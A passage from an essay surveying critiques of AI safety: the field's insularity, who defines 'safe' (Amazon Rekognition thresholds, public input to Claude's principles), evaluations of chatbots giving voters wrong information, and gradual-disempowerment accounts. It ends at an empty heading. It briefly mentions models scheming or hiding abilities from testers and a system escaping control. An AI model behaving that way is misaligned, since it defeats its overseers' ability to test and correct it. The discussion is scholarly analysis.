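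Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and accuses Torres of writing as though everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres concedes part of this, telling Hendrix that many employees of AI companies either don't share the vision or don't know how close they are to it. Ahmed found most interviewees earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. These objections may not undermine the history of the companies, because it is about a small number of founders. But the claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread needs evidence about the people who work there now, which a genealogy can't provide.

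Grouping people by ideology can also hide the disagreements that matter most for policy. Torres considers the futures that effective altruists and accelerationists imagine "more or less identical", but effective altruists tend to want AI slowed or regulated, while accelerationists want it built as fast as possible. Bareis and colleagues obscure the same difference when they name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, since he has campaigned against regulation based on fears of that risk.

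A more basic objection is that a belief's origin doesn't make it false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression while promoting eugenics, and social scientists who find eugenics repellent still use both methods. Likewise, the soundness of an argument that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on who first made it.

The origins of a belief can still matter as evidence. If people would have reached a conclusion whatever the facts were, their agreement adds little support for it, and outsiders have more reason to check their arguments. Origins may also explain why nobody asked certain questions. Torres finds almost no discussion in this literature of the futures that indigenous communities, Muslims or disabled people might want. That omission is worth correcting even if every argument about misalignment turns out to be right.

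Gebru and Torres conclude by recommending that people stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety protocols. Dobbe reached much the same position from system safety without making claims about anyone's ideology, so the recommendation doesn't depend on Gebru and Torres's account of the ideology's origins.

### Criticism from inside the field

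People in and around AI safety have made some of the same complaints about insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers, funders and evaluators who live in the same few cities and often share offices, friends and partners. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Ahmed, by contrast, told Hendrix about forum posts advising people to play down their links to effective altruism.

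The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to reply that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion takes place, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods the academics already had.

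Insularity can also distort results. Another group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, compared studies of "scheming" AI models to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. The group wanted better evidence because it took the risk of scheming seriously.

AI safety researchers defend staying outside the academic publishing system on the grounds that it is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with some overworked reviewers using ChatGPT to do their reviews. Joining the academic system would therefore delay publication and might not bring much scrutiny.

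Some of the distortion comes from ordinary commercial pressure rather than ideology, though Torres's account puts less emphasis on that pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried to measure how much outside checking alignment research receives. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person coded the sample, which is small enough that the true rate of such citations could be as high as 28%. The measure is strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers check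 one another's work less than, say, psychologists do.

These insiders mostly want closer ties with academic machine learning, which would bring in more computer scientists but not necessarily any sociologists. Critch dissents and, unusually, asks for a theory of society. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* looks beyond researchers and faults a technical community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action. But a coalition formed to support an alarm experts have already raised may give the public very little say over what the alarm is about.

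## Who decides what counts as safe

Suppose a bank installs software that blocks suspicious payments. It stops thieves from emptying accounts, but it also stops some migrants from sending money home. Engineers can measure how often each happens, but they can't determine by measurement how many blocked transfers are acceptable to prevent one theft. From cases like this, some critics argue that "safe" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who is protected, from what, and who is harmed as a result. They conclude that experts can't settle what is safe on their own.

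In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the issue in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's present and future dangers.

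That is mainly a claim about what causes harm, and a company could accept it while leaving every decision to its own staff. Two months later, Vallor and Luger addressed authority more directly in an article for the Edinburgh Futures Institute. They objected that Britain's AI Safety Summit would leave out so-called low-risk systems, and asked who had judged them low-risk. The summit also aimed to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions", and they asked which technical expert was trained to say whose values those were.

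Policymakers also disagree about what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI system could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang thinks this vagueness helps groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition, but it can also hide a political choice, as when limits on chip exports to China are described as a safety measure.

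### Thick alignment

Nelson developed the argument in an Oxford lecture in October 2023, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* summarises. She borrowed a distinction from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If one boy's eyelid twitches and another boy winks at a friend, a thin description is the same for both because it records only the movement. A thick description explains what the wink means to the boy and his friend. Nelson calls the technical work of encoding values in AI "thin alignment". Thick alignment would also mean examining how people use a system, who profits from it and who has power over whom, and giving the people the system affects a part in the decisions.

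In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2025), Nelson gives a later example of young people who became attached to chatbots and in some cases harmed or killed themselves. Developers had aligned those chatbots to some degree, but people used them for therapy and company, which she thinks anyone could have foreseen. Safety researchers can study such uses without consulting the public, and some now do, so the example supports her point about context better than her point about participation.

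While in government, Nelson and her team spent about a year consulting Americans before publishing the Blueprint. They began with a magazine article that gave readers a White House email address, held online discussions, and set aside two hours every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. Fewer people wrote in than the team expected. Nelson admits that the resulting principles, such as a right to know when AI has helped decide your mortgage application, contained nothing new to specialists. Specialists could perhaps have written the document in a week, but Nelson argues that it mattered who was saying it, and that people stuck on an automated phone line can now point to the document and know they aren't being unreasonable.

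### Sheep farmers and humility

Nelson also thinks governments explained COVID-19 vaccines badly. They described how a spike protein works when people were worried about how quickly the vaccines had appeared and what they might do to a child or a grandmother.

The sociologist Brian Wynne described a similar mistake in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government banned the sale of sheep there, and its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks. But they based this on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, from which the grass kept absorbing it. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

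The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would help. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens. The scientists ignored them, but later dropped the experiment for much the same reason. Officials tended to take the farmers' distrust for ignorance of science. Wynne argued that it was a sensible judgement of experts who had been too sure of themselves and had not asked about farming.

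The farmers in Wynne's study had facts that the experts lacked, which is a problem for the compromise in which experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values. But those facts were only about sheep, and the public's knowledge of AI is likely to be limited in a similar way. People who live in a heavily policed district may know what officers do when a database flags someone, which a developer may not, but these residents are unlikely to know whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers.

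*Technologies of Humility* (2003), by the science and technology studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff, argues that governments rely too much on methods such as formal risk assessment, which concentrate on what experts can calculate. Jasanoff's "technologies of humility" are methods for examining what those calculations leave out. She proposed asking how people have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, how gains and losses are distributed, and how people will learn from what happens. For example, a police force that wants face recognition would have to ask whether the problem it wants to solve is uncaught suspects or wrongful stops, and how it would find out that it had stopped the wrong person.

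### The dispute over a confidence threshold

By 2018, police in the United States were using Amazon's Rekognition, which compares faces and scores how similar they are. The customer sets a confidence threshold and normally sees only the matches that score above it. The watchdog group POGO's *About-Face* explains that each system has its own scale, so a score of 80% does not mean a match has an 80% chance of being right.

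The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition by searching a database of 25,000 arrest photos for every member of Congress. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports 28 false matches at the default threshold of 80%. Nearly 40% of those matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. From these figures, about 10% of the members of color had a false match, compared with about 4% of the others.

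Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who said 80% was fine for photos of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying people. Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning services, wrote that people should not "throw away the oven because the temperature could be set wrong", as GeekWire reported. But Amazon had chosen the default threshold, and its advice to police kept changing, as POGO and ACLU (2018) record.

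| Date | Source of the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Amazon's blog post with an Oregon sheriff's office on searching arrest photos | 85% |
| 26 July 2018 | Spokesperson's advice for police | At least 95% |
| 27 July 2018 | Wood's advice for police | 99% |
| 2019 | What reporters found the same sheriff's office using | No minimum |

Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Amazon ran a similar test at a 99% threshold, with more than 30 times as many faces, and found no false matches of members of Congress. This is good evidence that the threshold matters. But a higher threshold also misses more genuine matches, which neither test measured because the people being searched for weren't supposed to be in the database.

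Suppose that over a year a low threshold gives the police 400 correct leads and 300 wrong ones, while a high threshold gives them 250 correct leads and 10 wrong ones. Raising the threshold spares 290 innocent people and loses 150 correct leads. That is worth doing if a wrong lead is more than about half as bad as a lost correct one (150/290 ≈ 0.52). Engineers can count the leads, but they can't calculate how bad a wrong one is, because that depends on what the police do to people they wrongly suspect and on how much weight everyone else gives to it.

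In Oregon, Amazon and the sheriff's office made that judgement together. An Amazon spokesman defended the office as "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", and Amazon's Wood stressed that officers reviewed every lead. Wood had suggested that governments could set the threshold for police, so even Amazon did not treat it as purely technical.

### Vagueness and dissent

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) use the dispute between Amazon and the ACLU over Rekognition in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that safety is a vague idea that better data won't make precise. On their reading, Amazon judged the tool by its agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by what the public is owed, including people who had agreed to nothing. The two sides could have accepted the same error counts and still disagreed. It was also unclear whether engineers should refine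 the tool until cities could rely on it or cities should reform their institutions to cope with it.

In a longer version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) compare the problem to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Some people think there is an exact number that nobody has found yet. Their counterparts in AI try to learn people's true preferences from behaviour, as in preference training. Others think no single scale can capture what people value, and defend the right to refuse a system altogether. Still others think communities use words differently, and look for measures of fairness that enough people can accept. Dobbe and colleagues find something useful in each view but think none is enough. They prefer the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, where neither option is better and the two aren't equal, so people have to commit to one.

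They want developers to open channels for dissent throughout this process. Before anyone builds a system, the people it would affect should help define the problem, and not building the system should remain an option. Dissenters should then be able to challenge what the model represents and how developers test it. With Rekognition, they could have asked Amazon to block police searches or contested the default 80% confidence threshold. Once a system is in use, people need "exit", a way to leave it, and "voice", a way to change it.

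Dobbe and colleagues suggest that vulnerable groups might opt out of a publicly run system, but exit is hard to arrange for face recognition. A camera would have to recognise people in order to ignore them, and wanted criminals would have a strong reason to opt out. Voice, meaning a say in how the system is run, therefore matters more here. But Dobbe and colleagues go too far in calling deliberation the goal of AI safety rather than the means, because someone the police arrest by mistake has not been kept safe, even if the public debated the threshold well.

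Objections also had little effect at first. Before the ACLU published its test, Amazon's own employees, 19 investor groups, nearly 70 organisations and more than 150,000 petitioners had objected, but the company kept selling Rekognition to police. In June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, it paused police use for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 (ACLU, 2021). Amazon has since told Computer Weekly that it never relaxed the pause, but Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* mentions reports that the Justice Department used Rekognition under contracts that bypassed the pause.

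### Alignment as a conflict over whose objectives count

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) extends the argument from safety to alignment. In economics, a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent", who carries it out. LaCroix treats an AI system as an agent with many principals, including its developers, its users and the people it affects. The system can go wrong because its objective poorly represents what the principals want, because they can't see what it is doing, or because they want different things.

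Software that predicts crime can fail in all of these ways. It learns from arrests, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. Officers then patrol those places more and make more arrests, and the residents have the least chance of correcting the data. LaCroix therefore wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and calls talk of solving alignment a category mistake.

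On this view, alignment gets harder as systems become more general and reach more people, because more principals (the people a system is meant to act for) will disagree. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because its goal was narrow and few people had a direct stake in it. LaCroix admits that consulting more people can make the objective harder to define.

LaCroix also argues that there are effectively no specific values that everyone shares. This seems overstated. Almost nobody wants an AI agent to wipe a hospital's records by mistake, and engineers can work on preventing that without first deciding whose values count. People start to disagree when prevention has drawbacks, such as a slower agent or closer monitoring of its users.

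### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic's researchers chose the principles it originally used for constitutional AI, but in 2023 the company tried letting the public choose a model's principles. It worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask about 1,000 American adults for principles, and published the results as *Collective Constitutional AI*.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and software groups voters with similar opinions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across the opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's principles. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. A model trained on them did about as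 well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias.

Anthropic did not adopt the public's version as a whole. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts.

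The exercise shows that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. It also supports the worry that participation becomes one more input, because the participants couldn't decide whether Anthropic should build the model, whom it should sell to, or what should happen to their principles afterwards. Because the researchers looked for agreement, they left out statements that divided people, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty. Those are the hard choices that Dobbe and colleagues most wanted people to debate.

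### Power, majorities and delay

Dobbe and colleagues know that companies can co-opt participation. They want democratic bodies with enough power to impose oversight, especially on companies and governments, which amounts to asking for law. Nelson doubts that the United States will pass such laws soon, so she appeals to companies' interests. She told Green that people won't fully adopt a technology that half of them distrust, and that some companies quietly want common rules so that competition doesn't force them to lower their standards. Her point about common rules is plausible, but the one about adoption looks weaker, because people have taken up chatbots in enormous numbers while telling pollsters that they distrust AI.

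Giving the public real power raises a different problem, since majorities can be wrong or selfish. If members of Congress had voted on the 80% threshold considering only their own risk, the majority, who faced a 4% chance of a false match, might have accepted it even though a minority faced a 10% chance. Dobbe and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that dissent keeps a majority in check and makes it treat its decisions as experiments it can revise. But dissent helps only if the majority listens. A legal right against wrongful arrest would protect the minority better, but then judges would decide part of what counts as safe.

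Deliberation is also slow. Nelson's team took most of a year to draft a nonbinding document, and developers can release several models in that time. Nelson replies that people should debate these questions before they need answers. The Human Genome Project, for example, funded research on its ethical and social implications from early on. When a Chinese scientist later announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos, scientists around the world condemned the experiment almost at once because they had already discussed the question for years. Nelson concedes that this discussion didn't prevent the experiment.

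Condemning an irreversible harm afterwards would do little good. For such risks, a public body could decide in advance which test results should stop a release, and technical researchers could test whether a model produces them. The researchers would still need the authority to stop a release over a danger that nobody had anticipated.

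## Assessing AI through its use and its gradual effects on institutions

A developer can know how often a model gives wrong answers without knowing whether they harmed anyone. Some critics have therefore developed ways to assess AI that start from how people use it, or from the harm itself. Others ask what AI might do to institutions over decades. The methods that start from use are easier to try out, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 are a good test case.

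### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed evaluating AI at three layers. The thirteen researchers, all at Google DeepMind, drew on Leveson's work on system safety and on Selbst and colleagues.

At the capability layer, evaluators test the system on its own. They may count its factual errors, look for stereotypes in its output or examine its training data. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system, for example to find out whether users trust it too much or whether it works better for some users than others. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on the economy, public institutions or the natural environment. Some of these effects appear only once many people use the system.

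Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and a result at one may point to a problem at another. For example, the energy a model uses per answer is a capability measure, while any strain its data centre puts on a town's water supply is a systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues define an "AI system" as a model and its filters. This leaves out users, as did the definition that Dobbe objected to in the first International AI Safety Report, but the other two layers of evaluation include them.

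Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most assessed the capability layer, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Even the capability tests were narrow. Of 83 evaluations of how systems misrepresent or demean groups of people, 60 covered only text. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the focus on capabilities is partly due to developers emphasizing capability results when they announce new models. Time is probably another reason, since a researcher can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon, while a study of a thousand people takes months.

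### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The testers judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

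Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them. Anthropic said some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit ran part of the test through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the ordinary website and found them similar. Meta made a stronger version of Anthropic's objection to a test in 2024, calling the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used a model for developers and not the product that the public uses, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

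The objection is reasonable in principle, since testing the wrong system provides little information about the right one. In Anthropic's case, the dispute is factual, and the nonprofit could settle it by publishing its comparison.

Both the test and the replies concern the capability layer. The 13.9% figure shows that these services often made mistakes on one set of questions in one month, but it isn't the error rate a typical voter would encounter. If the testers asked every service the same number of questions, the four services for which NPR gives no separate rate had an average error rate of about 7%, so a voter's risk of a wrong answer depended heavily on which chatbot they used.

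The result also depends on what the testers count as a mistake, since an answer can contain no false statements and still leave out the candidate someone would have voted for. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers a similar test of two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, in which the error rate had fallen to zero since an earlier round. But CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time. The models linked to a state election website in fewer than 40% of cases, although according to the study this was the most useful thing they could do for a voter.

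### What a study of voters would add

The 5.9% figure is the testers' prediction about people they did not observe. Whether a misleading answer does harm depends on what the voter does next. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) reports that a New Jersey voter said a chatbot would be the first source to consult but not the only one. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through a whole ballot with ChatGPT.

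Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how to vote, and 59,000 of them (5.9%) get an answer that could mislead them. If half of those people check the answer elsewhere, and the wrong detail matters to one in ten of the rest, 2,950 people may lose their vote. If nine in ten check, the number falls to 590. Testing more answers would make the 5.9% more precise, but researchers still wouldn't know which of these results to expect.

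Researchers could recruit people who had not yet registered to vote and randomly assign them to use a chatbot, a search engine or their election office's website. They could ask everyone for the registration deadline and record who had checked it. They could measure what people believed and planned to do, but not whether mistakes led people to miss the deadline, because they would have to correct any mistakes at once. The comparison matters because people also get deadlines wrong without AI. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time might still help someone who would otherwise have guessed.

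A study of voters would also reveal chatbot behaviour that single-question tests miss. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four named candidates who matched the views the reporters had described. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR in October that a chatbot may reinforce the way a voter already leans, so that people "leave more confident" without having learned much. An evaluator could detect that only by measuring people's confidence and knowledge before and after the conversation.

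### What no test of answers can show

Whether chatbots change an election is a question about systemic impact. During Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave ChatGPT a detailed profile of a voter who agreed with the opposition party Tisza. ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of those tests. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* notes that the researchers did not claim this had affected the result. The tests used fictional voters, so they could not have measured such an effect.

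People also adapt to chatbots, which can make a test outdated even if the model stays the same. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, found that chatbots barely mentioned the campaign's priorities. Lloyd published a page of questions and answers, and the chatbots' descriptions soon improved. That was harmless, but an opponent could use the same method to spread an attack. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to repeat.

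Errors may also matter more when everyone gets the same ones. A misinformed neighbour misleads a few friends, and another neighbour may correct them, but a popular chatbot could give a whole district the same wrong date. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom planned to get political information from chatbots. That share could decide a close race if the chatbots' errors favoured the same candidate.

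American states record who votes, so researchers could compare turnout over several elections between places where people rely on chatbots to different degrees. They would struggle to separate the chatbots' effect from other differences between those places. Weidinger and colleagues admit that noise and complexity make systemic impacts hard to assess. Developers would also have replaced the models several times before the results arrived. Testing a chatbot's answers is much less informative about elections, but a company can act on the results before an election takes place.

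### Letting affected people define the impact

Someone also has to decide which effects an evaluation should look for. An impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, such as the environmental reports that many governments require before anyone builds a motorway. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a measure that institutions agree will stand in for a harm, so that they can hold someone responsible for it. For example, an airport's assessment may record noise in decibels, when the harm to residents is lost sleep.

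A company that chooses the measures by itself tends to choose those it can already collect, and to overlook harms that don't fit them. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want the people who might be harmed to help define the impacts, and an outside body to have the authority to judge the assessment and demand changes.

In the election test, the testers defined harm as a missed deadline, a wrong day or a skipped step. Voters and election clerks might add others. A person with a criminal conviction could face prosecution after a chatbot wrongly said they were allowed to vote. Someone with two jobs might complain about a correct answer that failed to mention early voting. Clerks might count the hours they spend on the phone correcting chatbots' errors. Including any of these harms would change the questions testers ask and how they mark the answers.

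Affected people who help design the measure have more influence than raters in preference training, who only supply data. Their involvement can also improve the science. The problem with decibels is their construct validity, and people kept awake by the noise are well placed to notice it.

Data & Society, the research institute where Metcalf works, has tried a participatory approach with public bodies. A pilot project on object-recognition software in San José, California, led to a trial comparing several suppliers' systems. The method seems to suit a city buying one system for its own streets. It is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which about half of American adults now use, because nobody can assemble everyone affected, and those who take part may not represent the rest.

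### Working back from the harm

The Knight Institute model, a 2026 proposal for policymakers, also starts from harm but focuses on where to intervene. It favours combinations of measures that prevent harm to people over measures that only reduce the hazard in one component. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities treated the broken levees as the hazard and built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But nearly 1,400 people had died, partly because of run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which stronger levees don't fix.

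An analyst who applied this to the election would begin with a citizen who wanted to vote and couldn't, and then identify everything that contributed. Improving the chatbot is one remedy. Election offices could also publish their deadlines in a form software can read reliably, and companies could send every question about deadlines to the office's own page. Changing the law could make some errors almost harmless. Michigan lets people register in person on election day, so a voter whom Claude misled about the online deadline could still have registered with the local clerk and voted. Texas closes registration about a month before an election, so the same mistake there could keep someone from voting, even though both mistakes would get the same score on a test of the chatbot's answers.

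The model also includes four criteria for choosing who should carry out each remedy: independence, representativeness, expertise and the practical capacity to act. Companies often have the capacity but lack independence. The main worked example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, some of them made with AI. Developers can stop their AI models from producing such images, but organisations that work with victims are better at identifying the images. Payment companies can cut off websites that profit from them, and a 2025 American law requires platforms to remove them on request.

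One weakness of working back from a harm is that somebody must have thought of the harm. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause trouble in many settings that nobody has mapped, and fixing the fault once may be cheaper than protecting each setting. The approach does allow for fixes to AI models themselves, particularly where the output is the harm, as with the images. It would also make organisations that use AI responsible only for the risks of their own uses. That is fair to a small business with a chatbot on its website, but it leaves regulators to notice harms that arise only from many uses together.

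### Four accounts of gradual change

Harms of that kind are close to the structural risks that Google DeepMind's safety plan set aside, and several theories now make them central. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions that no longer need people could stop serving them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, compares large models with markets and bureaucracies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet.

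The table shows what researchers would have to track to test each account, and for how long.

| Account | What to track | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | How harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs worsen one another, and how well societies recover | Years or decades, up to a collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | How much the economy, culture and the state still depend on people, and how far they still respond to them | Years or decades, with no fixed date |
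| Farrell and colleagues | What information AI discards, and which groups gain or lose power as a result | Generations; their comparisons go back more than two centuries |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | How fast organisations adopt AI, and what happens to output, jobs and misuse | Decades |

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, a very capable system escapes control and overwhelms humanity in a single event or a short series of events. In the "accumulative" kind, AI contributes to many disruptions that a society could survive one at a time, such as waves of manipulation, attacks on infrastructure, mass surveillance and economic shocks. These weaken trust and the society's capacity to respond, until it collapses after an event it could once have coped with, such as a large cyberattack.

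Whether small harms accumulate depends on how well societies recover between them. A hypothetical society might start with 100 units of capacity to cope, lose five in each disruption, and regain four before the next. After fifty disruptions, it would have lost half its capacity. If it regained all five each time, it would have lost nothing. The number and size of the disruptions are the same in both cases, so a list of AI incidents can't show by itself that a society is heading for collapse.

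The best evidence against Kasirzadeh's account would therefore be societies that recover fully from each disruption, or learn from it and cope better with the next. Researchers could check whether hospitals take longer to restore their systems after each attack, or whether trust in elections returns after each scandal. Ecologists use a similar method on lakes, where slower recovery from small disturbances can be an early sign of sudden change. Without such measurements the account is hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that the collapse hasn't come yet.

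Kasirzadeh's account gives people who study everyday harms and people who worry about extinction a reason to collect the same data. But it treats trust and rights as important largely because they help prevent collapse. Someone who objects to surveillance in a stable and prosperous country would need a different argument.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues come mostly from the AI safety field. They include David Krueger, who complained about the field's isolation from academic publishing, and David Duvenaud, who has worked on alignment evaluation at Anthropic. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive anyone.

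One argument about AI's gradual effects starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Companies need workers and customers. Even an unpopular ruler has to worry about strikes and mutinies. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to use them, and the people they replaced would lose the leverage they had from being needed. Citizens could still vote, but officials would have less reason to respect their votes. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since rulers who don't need to tax their citizens often give them little say.

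The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to lobby for favourable laws, and AI-made media could persuade people that the laws were reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if it involved no sudden attack.

This argument would be weaker if workers kept a large share of national income even after AI could do most of their tasks, because the process would then never start. It would also be weaker if people lost their economic importance but kept their political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway gets part of its income from oil and has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the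 dependence that helped create them. They aren't conclusive, because pensioners live among working relatives who would defend them, and Norway still needs its taxpayers.

The charge of instrumental treatment doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues' account well. They worry that people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### AI as a social technology

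Farrell, a political scientist, wrote the 2025 paper with a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They describe large models as a way for people to use information that others have gathered, like libraries and markets, and think it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents in the making. Just as a price sums up many facts about production in one number, so that buyers don't need to know them, a language model sums up a vast amount of writing in a form that people can query. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

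Every such summary leaves things out. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, suggest that researchers ask what each one omits and who gains from the omission. Their example is grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which merchants sorted into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poor until the mixture barely qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to protest because the system looked purely technical.

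AI systems tend to work best on what is common in their training data and to leave out what is less common. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots before the municipal elections of March 2026. The chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local ones.

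The effects on power are harder to predict. In China, senior officials have long used statistics to judge their subordinates, who have responded by manipulating the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if senior officials turned to AI-written reports, their subordinates would start shaping the documents that the AI reads. Either group might gain power. AI would then change which people have influence, whereas in gradual disempowerment people as a whole lose it.

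The account would be hard to defend if institutions began to pursue goals that no person or group had wanted, and researchers traced those goals to AI systems. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "scaling", or using more data and computing power, would not change this. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which already poses a difficulty for the account. Farrell and colleagues could reply that developers achieved this by more than scaling, or that an agent which pursues its user's goals hasn't chosen any of its own. But their contrast between models and agents was always too sharp, because a company is also a social technology and can act in ways that none of its employees intended.

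Farrell and Shalizi are more convincing when they argue that expectations about AI can weaken institutions whether or not those expectations come true. They recall asking someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would damage national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

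### AI as normal technology

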